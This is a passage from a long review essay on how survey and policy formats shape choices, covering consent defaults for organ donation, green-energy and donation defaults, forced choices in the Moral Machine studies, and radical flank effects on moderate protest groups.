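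Even that gap may not be due to the law. Spain and England have similar consent rules, but Spain had 46.7 deceased donors per million people in 2022, according to *Qualitative Content and Discourse Analysis Comparing the Current Consent Systems*, while England had about 21 in 2025. Later researchers therefore studied countries that changed their consent laws. Dallacker and colleagues followed Argentina, Chile, Sweden, Uruguay and Wales for at least two decades each. The odds of donation rose by about 2.7 percent a year regardless of the law. They estimated that the change in law itself lowered the odds by 1.7 percent, with a plausible range from a 6.6 percent fall to a 3.5 percent rise.

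In *Crowding-out effects of opt-out defaults*, Güntürkün, Studte and colleagues (2025) compared six countries that switched to an opt-out rule with 18 that kept an opt-in rule. Deceased donors rose by 1.2 per million on average, which could easily be chance. Living donors fell by 4.6 per million, or 29 percent. The researchers' surveys and experiments suggest that this happened because people under an opt-out rule are more likely to think there are already enough organs. But the size of the fall is uncertain. England, Scotland and the Netherlands switched in 2020 or 2021, when the pandemic was disrupting transplants. The estimates for the three earlier switchers were also negative but not statistically significant on their own.

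Changing the default does so little for deceased donation partly because families often refuse. Jansen, Wind and colleagues (2026), in *Five years after introduction of an opt-out consent system for organ donation*, found that in both England and the Netherlands, more than half of families refuse when their relative never recorded a decision. The lack of a record gives a family little evidence of what the person wanted. Families seem to give more weight to an active "yes". Kessler and Roth (2025) cite figures from New England in which doctors recovered organs from brain-dead potential donors 33 to 44 percentage points more often if the person had registered, though people who register may also have families who favour donation.

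The share of all potential donors for whom hospitals obtained consent barely moved. It went from 37 to 36 percent in England and from 34 to 36 percent in the Netherlands. (The published table has the two Dutch rows the wrong way round, as the yearly totals in the same paper show.)

### Electricity, gifts and end-of-life care

Defaults can have a large effect when nobody else has to approve the choice. In *Domestic uptake of green energy promoted by opt-out tariffs*, Ebeling and Lotz (2015) report a randomized trial with German electricity customers. According to Stanford News' *Stanford researcher identifies strategy to guide consumers to green energy choices*, the trial covered nearly 42,000 households, and green power cost them about $21 more a year. Preselecting the green contract raised its share of purchases from about 7 to 69 percent. Support for the Green Party in a county predicted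 green purchases only when customers had to opt in, so the default seems to have outweighed people's politics.

Other trials have provided less support for green defaults. The IIIEE, an environmental institute at Lund University, describes a randomized experiment in the UK whose results challenged most of the laboratory evidence. Åsa Löfgren and colleagues varied the default for carbon offsets on a conference registration page and found no systematic effect.

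A default donation amount can change what individuals give without changing the total. Altmann, Falk and colleagues (2014), in *Defaults and Donations*, ran an 11-month experiment on a German fundraising website, covering about 684,000 visits to its donation pages. The amount box started at €10, €20, €50 or zero, and donors could type in any amount.

| Amount already in the box | Donors who gave exactly that amount | Donors who gave that amount when the box started at zero | Visitors who gave anything | Average gift per visitor |
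|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zero | – | – | 3.35% | €1.69 |
| €10 | 22% | 16% | 3.39% | €1.70 |
| €20 | 23% | 13% | 3.35% | €1.68 |
| €50 | 19% | 12% | 3.23% | €1.77 |

Gifts clustered at the default amount, but the differences between the averages were not statistically significant. The €10 and €20 defaults led some donors to give more and others to give less. The €50 default mostly led people to give more, but slightly fewer visitors gave at all.

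The same donors could also add a percentage to support the website, and here a higher default did raise more money. Contributions to the website came to 2.9 percent of donations when the preselected rate was 5 percent, and 4.8 percent when it was 15 percent. Hardly anyone wanted to add more than the preselected rate, so the default led few people to give less. A charity therefore can't conclude from a cluster of gifts at its preset amount that the preset is raising more money, because some of those donors may otherwise have given more.

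Defaults also affect choices in advance directives, documents in which people state what treatment they want if they become too ill to say. In a 2013 trial by Scott Halpern and colleagues, seriously ill patients filled in real directives. When the form preselected comfort care, 77 percent chose it, compared with 61 percent when there was no default and 43 percent when the form preselected treatment to prolong life.

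*Structuring healthcare advance directives* reports a similar test with Chinese patients who had advanced cancer. When comfort care was preselected, 33 percent chose it, compared with 16 percent on a form without a default. When life-prolonging treatment was preselected, 66 percent chose it, compared with 37 percent on a form without a default. But the study had another form without a default, on which 58 percent chose life-prolonging treatment, only eight points fewer than when it was preselected. The paper concludes that these patients had no deep preferences about treatment, but that can't be true of all of them, since two-thirds of those who saw comfort care preselected rejected it.

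### Three causes

Researchers usually give three reasons for default effects. One is effort, since accepting the default saves people from filling in a form or making an unpleasant decision. An experimenter can isolate this cause by keeping the default the same and varying how hard it is to switch or to think about the choice. In Johnson and Goldstein's experiment, switching took one click, so paperwork can't explain the 40-point gap.

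White and colleagues (2021), in *The Limits of Defaults*, varied how long people had to decide. Defaults had more influence when time was short, and little or none when people had longer. This suggests that people use the default to save mental effort, though someone in a hurry might also treat it as a recommendation. Having more time does not always remove the effect, since the default influenced donors on the German website even though they could take as long as they liked.

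The second cause is implied endorsement. People may assume that whoever set the default thinks it is the best choice for them. Altmann, Falk and Grunewald (2022) tested this in the laboratory by varying how closely the default-setter's interests matched the chooser's. Whether people accepted a default depended on this match and on how well informed they were. Both are sensible things to consider when treating a default as evidence. A patient, for example, has more reason to follow a default set by a doctor who wants the patient to do well than one set by a hospital trying to save money. But people also followed defaults more readily than equally informative advice, so endorsement is probably not the whole explanation.

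The third is that people judge the other options by what they would gain or lose compared with the default. A resident choosing between the light and medium pollution rules might count a loss twice as heavily as an equal gain. If the light rule is the default, switching to medium means losing $20 (−2) and preventing ten more deaths (+1). If the medium rule is the default, switching to light means ten more deaths (−2) and saving $20 (+1). Either switch is a net loss to the resident, who therefore stays with the default.

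To test this explanation, researchers have to change how people compare the options without changing the effort required or the apparent recommendation. Isaac Dinner, Johnson and colleagues did so in 2011 with a choice between energy-saving and ordinary light bulbs. People tended to think first of reasons for keeping the default bulb. When the researchers prompted them to consider the options in a different order, the default effect shrank.

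Whether a default effect is a mistake depends on its cause. Keeping the default is reasonable when it is a trustworthy recommendation, or when it saves effort on a trivial choice. It is harder to defend changing one's mind about how many deaths are worth $20 just because the default rule was different.

### The dispute over publication bias

*When and why defaults influence decisions* (Jachimowicz, Duncan and colleagues, 2019) combined 58 studies with a total of 73,675 participants. On average, a default shifted decisions by 0.68 standard deviations. Behavioral Scientist's *Defaults Are Not the Same by Default* translates this into a difference of 27 percent in how often people choose an option, roughly the gap between 37 and 63 people in 100. Defaults had more effect when people saw them as recommendations or as the status quo, and less effect on environmental choices.

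The results varied widely around this average, however. White and colleagues note that 98 percent of the variation reflected real differences between studies rather than chance, and that many studies found no effect or a negative one.

A larger dispute concerns nudges, a broad group of techniques that includes defaults, reminders and simpler information. In *The effectiveness of nudging* (2022), Mertens, Herberz and colleagues combined 447 effects and found an average of 0.43 standard deviations. Maier, Bartoš and colleagues replied in *No evidence for nudging after adjusting for publication bias* (2022) that this figure was far too high. If journals mainly publish statistically significant results, a small study will be published only if its estimate is large. Published effects will then be largest in the smallest studies, and statisticians can use that pattern to estimate what the average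 would be without the bias.

After this correction, the average fell to 0.04, with a plausible range from 0 to 0.14. For changes to the structure of a choice, the category that includes defaults, the corrected average was 0.12, and the data were about as likely with an effect as without one. When Maier and colleagues used only the most precise estimate from each study, this average was 0.23, and the data were about three times as likely with an effect as without one.

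Data Colada, a blog about research methods, objected that an average over such different interventions has little meaning. In Bayesian Spectacles' *Rejoinder*, Maier and colleagues agreed that the variety of studies was an important issue. Their original reply had also said that some nudges might work even if the average effect was zero. (Other critics of the meta-analysis made an explicit exception for defaults.)

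Hardaker, Asanov and colleagues (2026) applied the same kind of correction to 144 estimates of how well interventions without financial incentives get people to act on climate change. In *No evidence that nonincentivized behavioral interventions effectively mitigate climate change*, they estimated a 98 percent probability that the average effect is zero. The 11 estimates for nudges slightly favoured an effect. The overall evidence was inconclusive when the researchers corrected only for the selection of significant results, and not for other reasons why small studies might find larger effects.

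Neither reanalysis gives a separate figure for defaults, so neither shows that defaults fail. But both give reason to doubt that the true average is as high as 0.68. Publication bias is less of a concern for the German trials of electricity contracts and donations, because they were too large for chance to produce such strong effects on individual choices.

### Doing nothing in a moral dilemma

In a trolley problem, "do nothing" is the default because the trolley stays on course unless the agent acts. It is also an omission, and many people think letting someone die is less wrong than killing. If people prefer to do nothing, either feature could be the reason.

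In the donation experiment, a visitor who does nothing gives nothing. The preset amount becomes a gift only if the donor fills in the payment details and confirms, so someone who gives the preset €20 has acted just as much as someone who types €30. Altmann and colleagues conclude that putting off a decision is unlikely to explain why gifts clustered at the preset amounts. Defaults of this kind can therefore influence people who have no preference for omissions over actions.

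Doing nothing usually keeps things as they are. In 1992, Ilana Ritov and Jonathan Baron separated the two by describing situations that would change unless someone acted. People still tended to prefer inaction, which suggests that some of their apparent attachment to the status quo is a preference for doing nothing.

A trolley experiment could use a control panel with two settings, "stay on course" and "divert". The agent would have to press "confirm" for either setting to take effect, and the experimenter would vary which one was preselected. Any difference between the groups would be an effect of the preselection. In most existing trolley experiments, participants have to tick "do nothing". Doing nothing is an omission in the story, but selecting it takes as much effort as selecting any other answer, so laziness can't explain why people choose it.

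### Requiring an answer

Richard Thaler and Cass Sunstein, who popularized the idea of nudges, proposed requiring people to say whether they want to be organ donors. According to *Putting public policy defaults to the test*, they speculated that this could produce as many registrations as presumed consent. Johnson and Goldstein's experiment supports them, since almost as many people agreed to be donors when there was no default as when they had to opt out, but those choices were hypothetical. When Kessler and Roth studied real registrations, a yes-or-no question was no more effective than asking people to opt in.

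The Dutch reform came close to requiring an answer from every adult. The government recorded those who didn't reply as having "no objection", a category that now covers 24 percent of registrations. Another 34 percent are "yes", 31 percent are "no", and in 11 percent the person leaves the decision to someone else. Asking everyone also produced many more explicit refusals. Among potential donors whose records hospitals checked, the share who had registered a "no" rose from 16 percent in 2017 to 39 percent in 2025. These refusals reduce the number of donors, but asking also protects people who would not otherwise have registered their objection.

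Even when a list has no preselected option, something will always happen if nobody answers. A website can require an answer before the user continues, as the German donation page did when its box started at zero. Visitors could still close the page, and about 97 percent of them gave nothing. In an emergency, an official who refuses to pick a rescue plan in effect chooses to delay the rescue.

Johnson and Goldstein suggest weighing the burden a default places on people who have to switch against the two kinds of error it can cause. In organ donation, an opt-in rule misses some people who were willing to donate, while an opt-out rule can take organs from people who were not. Whoever sets the default has to make a moral judgment about which error is worse before offering people the choice.

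## Forced choices and the option to choose neither

A forced choice leaves out answers such as "neither" and "both equally", which a question can allow even when it requires an answer. If 60 percent of people pick rescue plan A over plan B in a forced choice, those people may all firmly believe that A is better, or most of them may think the plans are equally good and have picked A only because they had to choose.

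### Reasons for not choosing

Suppose an official looks at hurricane plans A and B and declines to pick one. The official may be indifferent between them. In that case a coin toss would do, and raising the number of people A could save by one should be enough to make the official choose A. Or the official may suspect that one plan is better but be unable to tell which, and want more time or advice. Saving one more person under A might not help much with that. Dhar (1997) points out that people often have no clear ranking until they are forced to choose, so a forced answer may partly create the preference it is supposed to measure.

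Other people refuse on principle. An official asked whether to rescue men or women first might say that nobody should decide on that basis, and improving one of the plans wouldn't remove the objection. Some people decline because they believe a better option exists, such as borrowing boats from the next town and carrying out both plans. They would choose that option if it were offered, but a forced choice records them as supporting whichever plan they dislike less.

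A single "neither" box groups these people together, so an official who counts the ticks won't know whether to toss a coin, wait for advice, drop the question or look for another plan.

### The Moral Machine

*The Moral Machine experiment* (Awad, Dsouza and colleagues, 2018) describes a website where people judged accidents involving a self-driving car. The car could stay on course or swerve, and someone would die either way. Users clicked on the outcome they preferred. Each session had 13 accidents. The researchers studied nine features, including the victims' number, age, sex, fitness and social status, and whether they were crossing the road legally. About 2.3 million people made nearly 40 million decisions.

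The accidents varied several features at once, so the researchers estimated the influence of each by averaging over the others. Characters were 49 percentage points more likely to survive if they were young than if they were old. Users also strongly favoured humans over pets and larger groups over smaller ones, and had weaker preferences for women, fit people and people of high social status.

We can't tell from these averages how many people think age should matter. A gap of 49 points would appear if 49 percent of users always spared the young and the other 51 percent ignored age. It would also appear if every user spared the young in about three accidents out of four.

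In *Life and death decisions of autonomous vehicles*, Bigman and Gray (2020) asked about one feature at a time. They randomly assigned 2,352 people in the US and UK to one of two questionnaires. One offered only two answers, such as killing men to save women or killing women to save men. The other added a third, treating the lives of men and women equally.

When participants had only two answers to choose from, the results closely matched those of the Moral Machine, and 87.7 percent chose to save women over men. After equal treatment was added as a third answer, 97.9 percent chose to treat men and women equally. Equal treatment was also the most common answer for every other feature except the number of lives.

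This can happen without anyone changing their mind about men and women. A person who ranks equal treatment first, saving women second and saving men third will choose "save women" from the short list and "treat equally" from the long one. The results for gender are consistent with regularity, because both original answers lost support. But they challenge the inference from "most people chose women" to "most people want cars to favour women".

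### The reply and what was left of the dispute

In a published reply, Awad and colleagues objected that the first two answers used the word "kill" but the third did not, which made equal treatment sound harmless. An equally accurate third answer would be that the car should "indiscriminately kill children and elderly people".

Bigman and Gray had partly addressed this in a second study of 843 Americans, where the third answer was that the car should decide whom to save and whom to kill without considering the feature. On half the questions, support for equal treatment was 16 to 27 points lower than in the first study. But support was still 92.6 percent for gender, 88.8 percent for fitness and 84.7 percent for social status. The main exception was the question about obeying the law, where 53.1 percent wanted to spare people who obeyed it over people who broke it.

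The reply also argued that Moral Machine users could have expressed a belief in equality by ignoring age and choosing on other grounds. If nearly everyone had done so, the effect of age would have disappeared. That is true, but users would have had to apply their principle consistently over 13 accidents without any way to state it.

Awad and colleagues also had unpublished data from 585,531 users who adjusted sliders to show how much each feature should count. The midpoint of the age slider, for example, meant that young and old lives counted equally. Answers still leaned strongly towards saving humans, larger groups, the young and pedestrians who crossed legally. The most common answer for gender, fitness and social status was equality, although the same users had favoured high-status people in the accident scenarios. The researchers accepted that people would probably be unhappy if a car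 acted on that bias.

The sliders may also have biased people's answers, because each one started at a default, an estimate of the user's preference based on the accidents they had just judged. More than 99 percent of users moved at least one slider, but only about a third moved the least-adjusted one. The results were similar when the researchers counted only people who had moved the slider in question, but the starting point could still have influenced those people.

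The two teams largely agree about gender, fitness and status. They disagree mainly about age, where the result depends heavily on what people commit to by choosing the third answer.

### What should an impartial car do?

Paulo, Kirchmair and Bigman (2025) argue in *Impartiality Preferences in Sacrificial Moral Dilemmas Involving Autonomous Vehicles* that most people who choose "treat them equally" want impartiality, meaning that personal characteristics should not influence the decision. Impartiality alone doesn't determine which way the car should steer, so a programmer needs a further rule to determine who dies. The car could stay on course, choose at random, or alternate between staying on course and swerving.

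These rules are all impartial, but they have different consequences. If a woman is in the car's path and a man is beside the road, staying on course kills her. It would also kill a man in her position, so the rule ignores sex, but it doesn't give the two people the same chance of survival. Sometimes one rule isn't enough. Suppose the car will kill a mother and her child unless it swerves, and swerving can save only one of them. An impartial car should rule out staying on course, then choose at random which one to save.

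Paulo and colleagues gave 102 people nine dilemmas, each with a specific rule as the third answer. On average, 76 percent chose that answer when the rule was inaction, 67 percent when it was random choice and 61 percent when it was alternation. Inaction may have been the most popular partly because some people dislike making a car swerve into anyone, which is a separate preference from wanting to be impartial.

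| Third answer offered | Chose it for gender | Chose it for age |
|---|---|---|
| "Treat equally" (Bigman and Gray, first study) | 97.9% | 77.3% |
| Decide without considering the feature (Bigman and Gray, second study) | 92.6% | 61.1% |
| A specific impartial rule (Paulo and colleagues) | 89.5% | 41.2% |

Support for impartiality about gender hardly depended on the wording, but support for impartiality about age fell by almost half, and most people in the last study preferred to save the child. The samples differed, and the last was small, so wording may not explain the whole decline. I think the most likely explanation is that many people like the idea of treating young and old equally but don't want a car to kill a child because of it.

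### How people break a tie

*Seven (weak and strong) helping effects systematically tested in separate evaluation* (Erlandsson, 2021) shows that forced choices between helping men and helping women don't split about evenly, which they would if people who see the two as equally deserving chose at random. In ten studies with 9,187 participants, some people rated a single medical project, others rated two side by side and divided money between them, and others had to choose one of the two. Anyone who thought the projects equally good could use a random number generator to make the forced choice, though Erlandsson didn't record how many did.

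In the comparisons below, each project would treat six patients. Ratings run from 0 to 100, and the rating of the first group's project comes first.

| Patients | Rated separately | Rated side by side | Money given to the first group | Chose the first group when forced |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Women or men | 70, 71 | 71, 70 | 51% | 78% |
| Children or adults | 69, 67 | 75, 72 | 60% | 89% |
| People with healthy habits or heavy smokers and drinkers | 64, 65 | 70, 63 | 58% | 81% |
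| Patients treated now or in a year | 73, 70 | 81, 58 | 77% | 99% |

People rated and funded the projects for women and men almost identically, but 78 percent chose women when they had to pick. Erlandsson suggests that the view that men and women matter equally is the easiest to justify, and that when people can't express it, they choose the next easiest to justify, which is favouring women.

Part of the gap between ratings and choices arises because a choice shows which option a person prefers but not by how much. If everyone rated a project for children one point above a project for adults, the average ratings would be nearly equal, but everyone would choose the project for children. Erlandsson therefore also compared forced choices with the share of people who had rated each project higher, dividing ties equally. Forced choices still favoured women, children and people with healthy habits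 more than the ratings did. The two measures did not differ significantly in how much they favoured treating patients now rather than in a year.

A preference can be weak even if most people use it to break ties. When the choice was between treating four women and six men, only 31 percent chose the women, so two extra patients outweighed the preference for women. When the choice was between four children and six adults, 60 percent still chose the children. A survey that only compared equal numbers would have shown large majorities for women and for children, but not this difference in the strength of the two preferences.

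In an earlier study, *Moral preferences in helping dilemmas expressed by matching and forced choice* (2020), Erlandsson, Lindkvist and colleagues asked participants to fill in a missing number that would make two projects equally attractive, such as how many men one project must save to match another that saves women. When participants then chose between the projects, they tended to pick the one that was better on the more important feature. People who say two options are equally good may therefore still favor one when they have to choose.

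### Decoys when people can walk away

Most experiments on decoys and middle options force people to choose. In 2003, Ravi Dhar and Itamar Simonson tested what happens when shoppers can also buy nothing. Adding this option strengthened the attraction effect and weakened the compromise effect.

A likely reason is that some people choose the middle option because they can't decide, and choosing nothing is another way to avoid deciding. Suppose 35 of 100 residents choose the light rule on pollution, 45 the medium and 20 the strict. The council then adds "no opinion", and 20 people choose it, of whom 12 had chosen medium, five light and three strict. Among residents who choose either the medium or the light rule, the medium rule's share falls from 56 percent (45 out of 80) to 52 percent (33 out of 63), though none of the remaining residents has changed their answer.

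More surprisingly, the attraction effect grew stronger when people could abstain. If the decoy only helped undecided people make a choice they would rather have avoided, letting them abstain should have weakened its effect. The increase suggests that people feel comfortable choosing the target because it is better than the decoy. These were consumer choices, where buying nothing is normal and has little consequence, so the pattern may not hold for rescue plans. Still, a survey that finds strong support for a moderate policy should be more convincing if it let people say they had no view.

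### Stating both sides

A question can also restrict people by describing only one of the two outcomes. The usual switch version of the trolley problem describes only what happens if the bystander diverts the trolley and then asks whether to do it. Petko Kusev and colleagues (2016) added that not hitting the switch would save the one and kill the five. They also replaced the yes-or-no question with a choice between "sacrifice one workman in order to save five workmen" and "sacrifice five workmen in order to save one workman".

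According to a blog post from the Psychonomic Society, the odds that people would save the five were nearly 20 times higher with the full description. That change is large in percentage terms too. If 25 percent had chosen to save the five with the partial description, odds 20 times higher would mean about 87 percent with the full one. People also decided fastest when they had the full description and chose to save the five. Whichever description they read, they were less willing to push a man than to use a switch.

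Kusev and colleagues conclude that people judge in a more utilitarian way when they see all the consequences. However, the new wording also describes doing nothing as "sacrificing" five people, which someone who thinks killing is worse than letting die would reject. The format of the question could also matter by itself, as it seemed to in Wiegmann and Meyer's experiments. People in those experiments supported pushing less often when asked yes or no than when asked to pick from a list.

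### Paying to avoid the question

People sometimes abstain for reasons other than principle or doubt. In 2006, Jason Dana, Daylian Cain and Robyn Dawes let people leave a dictator game in which they could share $10 with a stranger. Anyone who left received $9, and the stranger got nothing and never learned that there had been a game. About a third left.

Someone who cared only about money would stay and keep all $10, and someone kinder could stay, keep $9 and give the stranger $1. In another version, the stranger would never find out about the game even if the participant stayed, and hardly anyone left. The people who paid to leave therefore seem to have been avoiding the stranger's disappointment, or the need to be generous to prevent it.

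Some of the generosity in ordinary dictator games therefore comes from people who would rather not have been asked. The same may be true of donors who give to a collector at the door but would have stayed in another room if they had known the collector was coming. These people don't want someone else to see them choose, whereas the official who refuses to rank men and women objects to the choice itself.

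### When to require an answer

The case for forcing a choice is that many real decisions can't be postponed. A car whose brakes have failed will hit someone, and Awad and colleagues argue that society must agree in advance on what it should do, however rare such accidents are. If a survey lets everyone answer "treat them equally", a programmer learns nothing from it about what the car should do when it can save only one person. People may also choose "neither" to look fair, or to leave an unpleasant decision to someone else.

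But even when a car has to hit someone, its programmer can write a rule that never mentions age or sex, or leave out the sensors that would detect them. In 2017, Germany's ethics commission on automated driving proposed prohibiting distinctions based on personal features. Bigman and Gray add that if the Moral Machine had made people choose between Black and white pedestrians, the totals might have revealed a racial bias, but wouldn't have shown that anyone wants racist cars.

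In their third study, 993 Americans chose between two cars. One based its decisions only on features of the situation, such as how many people would die, and the other also used personal features such as age, gender and status. Of the participants, 89.9 percent chose the car that ignored personal features. This was also a forced choice, but between policies that a government could adopt. The result still can't settle the dispute about age, because anyone who wanted cars to spare children had to choose the car that also favoured people by gender and status.

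Each format answers a different question, and the same person can consistently give what look like conflicting answers.

| Format | Question it answers |
|---|---|
| Choose one of two | Which would you pick if one of them had to happen? |
| Choose one, or "treat equally" | Should this difference decide the matter at all? |
| Rate or fund two options side by side | How much better is one than the other? |
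| Yes or no to a single act | Is this act acceptable? |
| Choose, or leave | Do you want to be the one who decides? |

A survey could first let people choose an option or abstain, and ask those who abstain whether they see a tie, feel unsure, object to the choice, or want a different option. It could then ask everyone which option they would pick if one of them had to happen. Policymakers would learn how many people want age to count and what the others would do if it had to. Researchers who give language models forced moral choices would learn the same. The order matters because people who have just chosen to save a child may be reluctant to say that age is irrelevant.

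## Extreme options and radical flanks

An extreme proposal can change what people think of a moderate one even when nobody asks them to choose between the two. Suppose one group in the city holds marches in favour of the medium air-pollution rule, while another blocks roads to demand a ban on petrol and diesel cars within a year. The blockades might win residents over to the marchers, or turn them against both groups.

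Sociologists call either outcome a radical flank effect, a term Herbert Haines coined in 1984. The effect is positive if a radical group's actions help more moderate groups with a similar cause, and negative if its actions harm them. In *Radical Flank Effects*, Haines explains that whether a group counts as radical or moderate depends on how legitimate its aims, language and tactics seem to outsiders. The label is relative. In his study of the American civil rights movement, Martin Luther King's Southern Christian Leadership Conference was radical compared with the older NAACP, according to Social Change Lab, which researches protest movements.

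### Three ways to help the moderates

The blockades could help the marchers in at least three ways. The marchers may look milder by contrast. The medium rule may become more appealing because it falls between the light rule and the ban, as in a compromise effect. Or residents and officials may want to end the disruption and see a deal with the marchers as the way to do it.

These explanations make different predictions about when the marchers would still gain.

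| Change to the example | If contrast is the cause | If the middle position is the cause | If people want to end the conflict |
|---|---|---|---|
| The blockaders demand only the medium rule | Still gain | No gain | Still gain |
| The light rule is no longer available | Still gain | No gain | Still gain |
| The blockades will stop whatever the council decides | Still gain | Still gain | No gain |

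They also differ in whether the change of mind is reasonable. Reopening the roads is a reason to back the medium rule, although giving in may encourage more blockades. People who back it because the marchers look mild next to the blockaders have learned nothing about whether its benefits outweigh its drawbacks.

### Radical tactics and radical aims

*Radical flanks of social movements can increase support for moderate factions* (Simpson, Willer and Feinberg, 2022) reports two online experiments that varied a group's tactics and aims separately. The first had 1,116 participants, an equal mix of Republicans, Democrats and independents. They read about an animal rights group that wanted either better conditions on farms or an end to all use of animals. In some versions its activists marched peacefully, and in others they blocked traffic, threw blood and entrails over meat trucks and in some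 cases advocated violence against farmers. Everyone then read the same description of another group, which held peaceful demonstrations against cruelty to farm animals.

The second experiment had 1,656 participants and used climate groups. The group whose demands and tactics varied wanted either to phase out fossil fuels in cars and buildings over 15 years or to end all fossil fuel use within one year. Its activists either marched or damaged fossil fuel companies' property and threw stones at employees' cars. The table shows how participants rated the group that was always peaceful.

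| Rating of the peaceful group | Other group used moderate tactics | Other group used radical tactics |
|---|---|---|
| Animal rights: how radical its tactics seemed (out of 7) | 2.28 | 2.15 |
| Animal rights: identification with the group | 4.09 | 4.44 |
| Animal rights: support | 5.01 | 5.25 |
| Climate: how radical its tactics seemed (out of 100) | 19 | 15 |
| Climate: identification with the group | 54 | 59 |
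| Climate: support | 69 | 73 |
| Climate: willingness to act for the group | 49 | 53 |

The increase in support was small, about 0.14 standard deviations in each experiment. In the animal rights experiment, the group that used radical tactics lost about four times as much support as the peaceful group gained. The effects did not depend on participants' political party.

Radical aims had no significant effect on support for the peaceful group in either experiment, though they slightly increased identification with it in the first. Simpson and colleagues suspect that the public trusts actions more than mission statements, which groups write to make themselves look good.

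If the peaceful groups had benefited from holding the middle position on policy, radical aims should have made more difference than they did. But this is a weak test, because the peaceful groups didn't propose a milder version of the same policy. The peaceful climate group educated the public and lobbied governments without naming a date for ending fossil fuels, so a radical demand to end them within a year didn't make the group's position the middle option.

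The results look more like an attraction effect. To anyone who dislikes violence, a violent group is clearly worse than a peaceful group with the same aims, but not clearly worse than supporting no group, because the violent group at least works for the cause. The violent group is therefore the decoy, and the peaceful group is the target.

Statistical analysis of the ratings supported the contrast explanation. Participants who read about radical tactics saw the peaceful group as less radical, so they identified with it more and supported it more. But the researchers measured these opinions rather than varying them, so some people may have identified with the group because they already supported it. Participants also rated the two groups one after the other, which Simpson and colleagues admit may have favoured a contrast effect. Someone who has just rated stone-throwers as highly radical may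 give marchers a lower score just to mark the difference.

### The M25 protests

In *Radical Climate Protests Linked to Increases in Public Support for Moderate Organizations*, Ostarek, Simpson and colleagues (2024) looked for the effect in a real campaign. In November 2022, activists from the British group Just Stop Oil spent a week climbing gantries above the M25, the motorway around London, to stop traffic. The polling company YouGov surveyed a nationally representative sample of 1,741 people just before the campaign and 1,415 of them again in the days after it ended.

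Social Change Lab, which organised the survey, reported that support for Friends of the Earth, a more moderate environmental group, rose from 50.3 to 52.9 percent. That rise alone is weak evidence of a flank effect, because the survey had no comparison group that missed the protests. The UN climate conference COP27 also began the day before the blockade and continued after it, so climate change was in the news anyway.

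People whose awareness of Just Stop Oil increased more also became more supportive of Friends of the Earth, but the link was weak. Each extra point of awareness was associated with 0.09 extra points of support. Average awareness rose by 0.21 points, so this link accounts for about 0.02 points of the 0.06-point rise in average support.

Even that third may not be due to the protests. People who heard more about Just Stop Oil may have been following climate news more closely, and other stories could have improved their opinion of Friends of the Earth. Social Change Lab replies that COP27 coverage should also have increased these people's support for climate policies, but it found no such link. That makes COP27 a less likely explanation but doesn't rule out news reports that mentioned both groups. The survey also asked about the two groups together, which may have made the difference between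 them more obvious.

### When the moderates gain nothing

Later experiments have had mixed results. In *The Radical Flank*, Dasch, Bellm and colleagues (2024) gave 485 people in the UK and 455 in the US made-up newspaper articles to read about environmental protests. In the British experiment, a peaceful group gained support when the other group in the article was violent instead of peaceful. In the American experiment, the main effect was that the violent group lost support when the article contrasted it with a peaceful one.

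The largest of these experiments found no sign that extreme protests benefit a more moderate group. In *Extreme Protest Tactics Reduce Support for the Climate Movement*, a preprint, a representative sample of 8,001 French participants read about protests ranging from a peaceful march to damaging infrastructure. The more extreme the protest, the less people supported the activists and policies such as a carbon tax on fossil fuel companies, and the less willing they were to join the climate movement.

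Joly, Wagner and Carstens (2025), in *Worth the Risk?*, asked 1,698 people in Germany to read about climate activists who either demonstrated in a park or blocked the street next to it. Average approval of the protest was 8.0 out of 11 when it was in the park and 5.9 when it blocked the street. The blockade did not change support for the activists' demands or feelings about Fridays for Future, a more moderate climate group. The participants were volunteers rather than a representative sample. Many already knew about road blockades by the group Last Generation, and 23 percent of those who read about the park wrongly remembered a blocked street. If people already have the radical group in mind, one more article about it does little to change which groups they compare.

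How moderates respond to radicals can also matter. *They're going too far* reports an Austrian experiment with 1,407 people in which a moderate climate group gained support from the presence of radicals only if it distanced itself from them rather than endorsing them. Chenoweth and Schock (2017) describe a similar case in the Texas women's movement, where moderates won a hearing from politicians by publicly separating themselves from radicals. It is reasonable to think better of a group for this, because condemning vandalism is evidence of how the group itself will behave.

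The evidence also conflicts on whether radical protests harm the cause as a whole. In *The activist's dilemma*, Feinberg, Willer and Kovacheff (2020) found that extreme protests reduced support for the movement in all six experiments and for its central cause in five. But *The backlash paradox of radical climate protests* (Anthropocene Magazine, 2025) reports that in two studies by Nylund and colleagues, with 178 Australian students and 511 British adults, extreme tactics turned people against the activists, with no evidence of reduced support for climate action. Simpson and colleagues likewise found no harm to wider support for animal welfare or climate policy.

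Violence may explain some of the disagreement. Chamberlain and Madsen concluded in a 2025 review that a negative flank effect seems more likely when radicals use violence, according to the University of Hamburg's *Study of the month*. But violence can't be the whole explanation, because the radical activists in the climate experiment by Simpson and colleagues threw stones at cars and the peaceful group still gained.

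### Evidence from history

Haines found that white donors gave more money to moderate black organisations as radical ones became prominent in the 1960s. He also counted the Civil Rights Act of 1964 and the Voting Rights Act of 1965 as positive flank effects, because Congress passed them during a racial crisis and they met long-standing demands of moderate organisations. If he is right, the laws are an example of politicians turning to moderates to settle a conflict, which an online experiment about invented groups can't reproduce. However, a reviewer of his book in Southern Changes complains that he doesn't make clear how he chose the organisations he included.

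Cause and effect are also hard to separate in such cases. Radicals may turn to extreme tactics because moderates are already getting most of the attention and support, and observers could then mistake those tactics for the cause of the moderates' success.

Dasch and colleagues also cite historical examples of backlash. Omar Wasow found that violent protests in the 1960s shifted public debate from civil rights to social control and led more white Americans to vote Republican. Other studies they cite found that a riot in Barcelona reduced support for the anti-austerity movement, and that Green parties got fewer votes in places near environmental sabotage. But after the Black Lives Matter protests of 2020, conservatives near a mix of peaceful and violent protests were more supportive of the protesters' main policy goals.

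Comparisons of campaigns across countries have produced mixed results. Two of the studies that Dasch and colleagues list found that radical flanks helped campaigns make progress, but Chenoweth and Schock found that armed groups had no significant effect on the outcomes of mass nonviolent campaigns.

### Asking for too much first

Fundraisers and salespeople sometimes use the door-in-the-face technique, in which they ask for something large, expecting a refusal, and then ask for what they actually want. Robert Cialdini and colleagues tested this in 1975 by asking students to work unpaid with young offenders for two hours a week over at least two years. When the students refused, the researchers asked them to accompany a group of young offenders on one trip to the zoo. Half agreed, compared with 17 percent of the students who heard only the smaller request.

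Genschow, Westfal and colleagues (2021) repeated the test in *Does social psychology persist over half a century?* and got similar rates of agreement. People who had refused a large request were also more likely to agree to a small one than people who had first received a different small request, so being asked twice doesn't explain the result.

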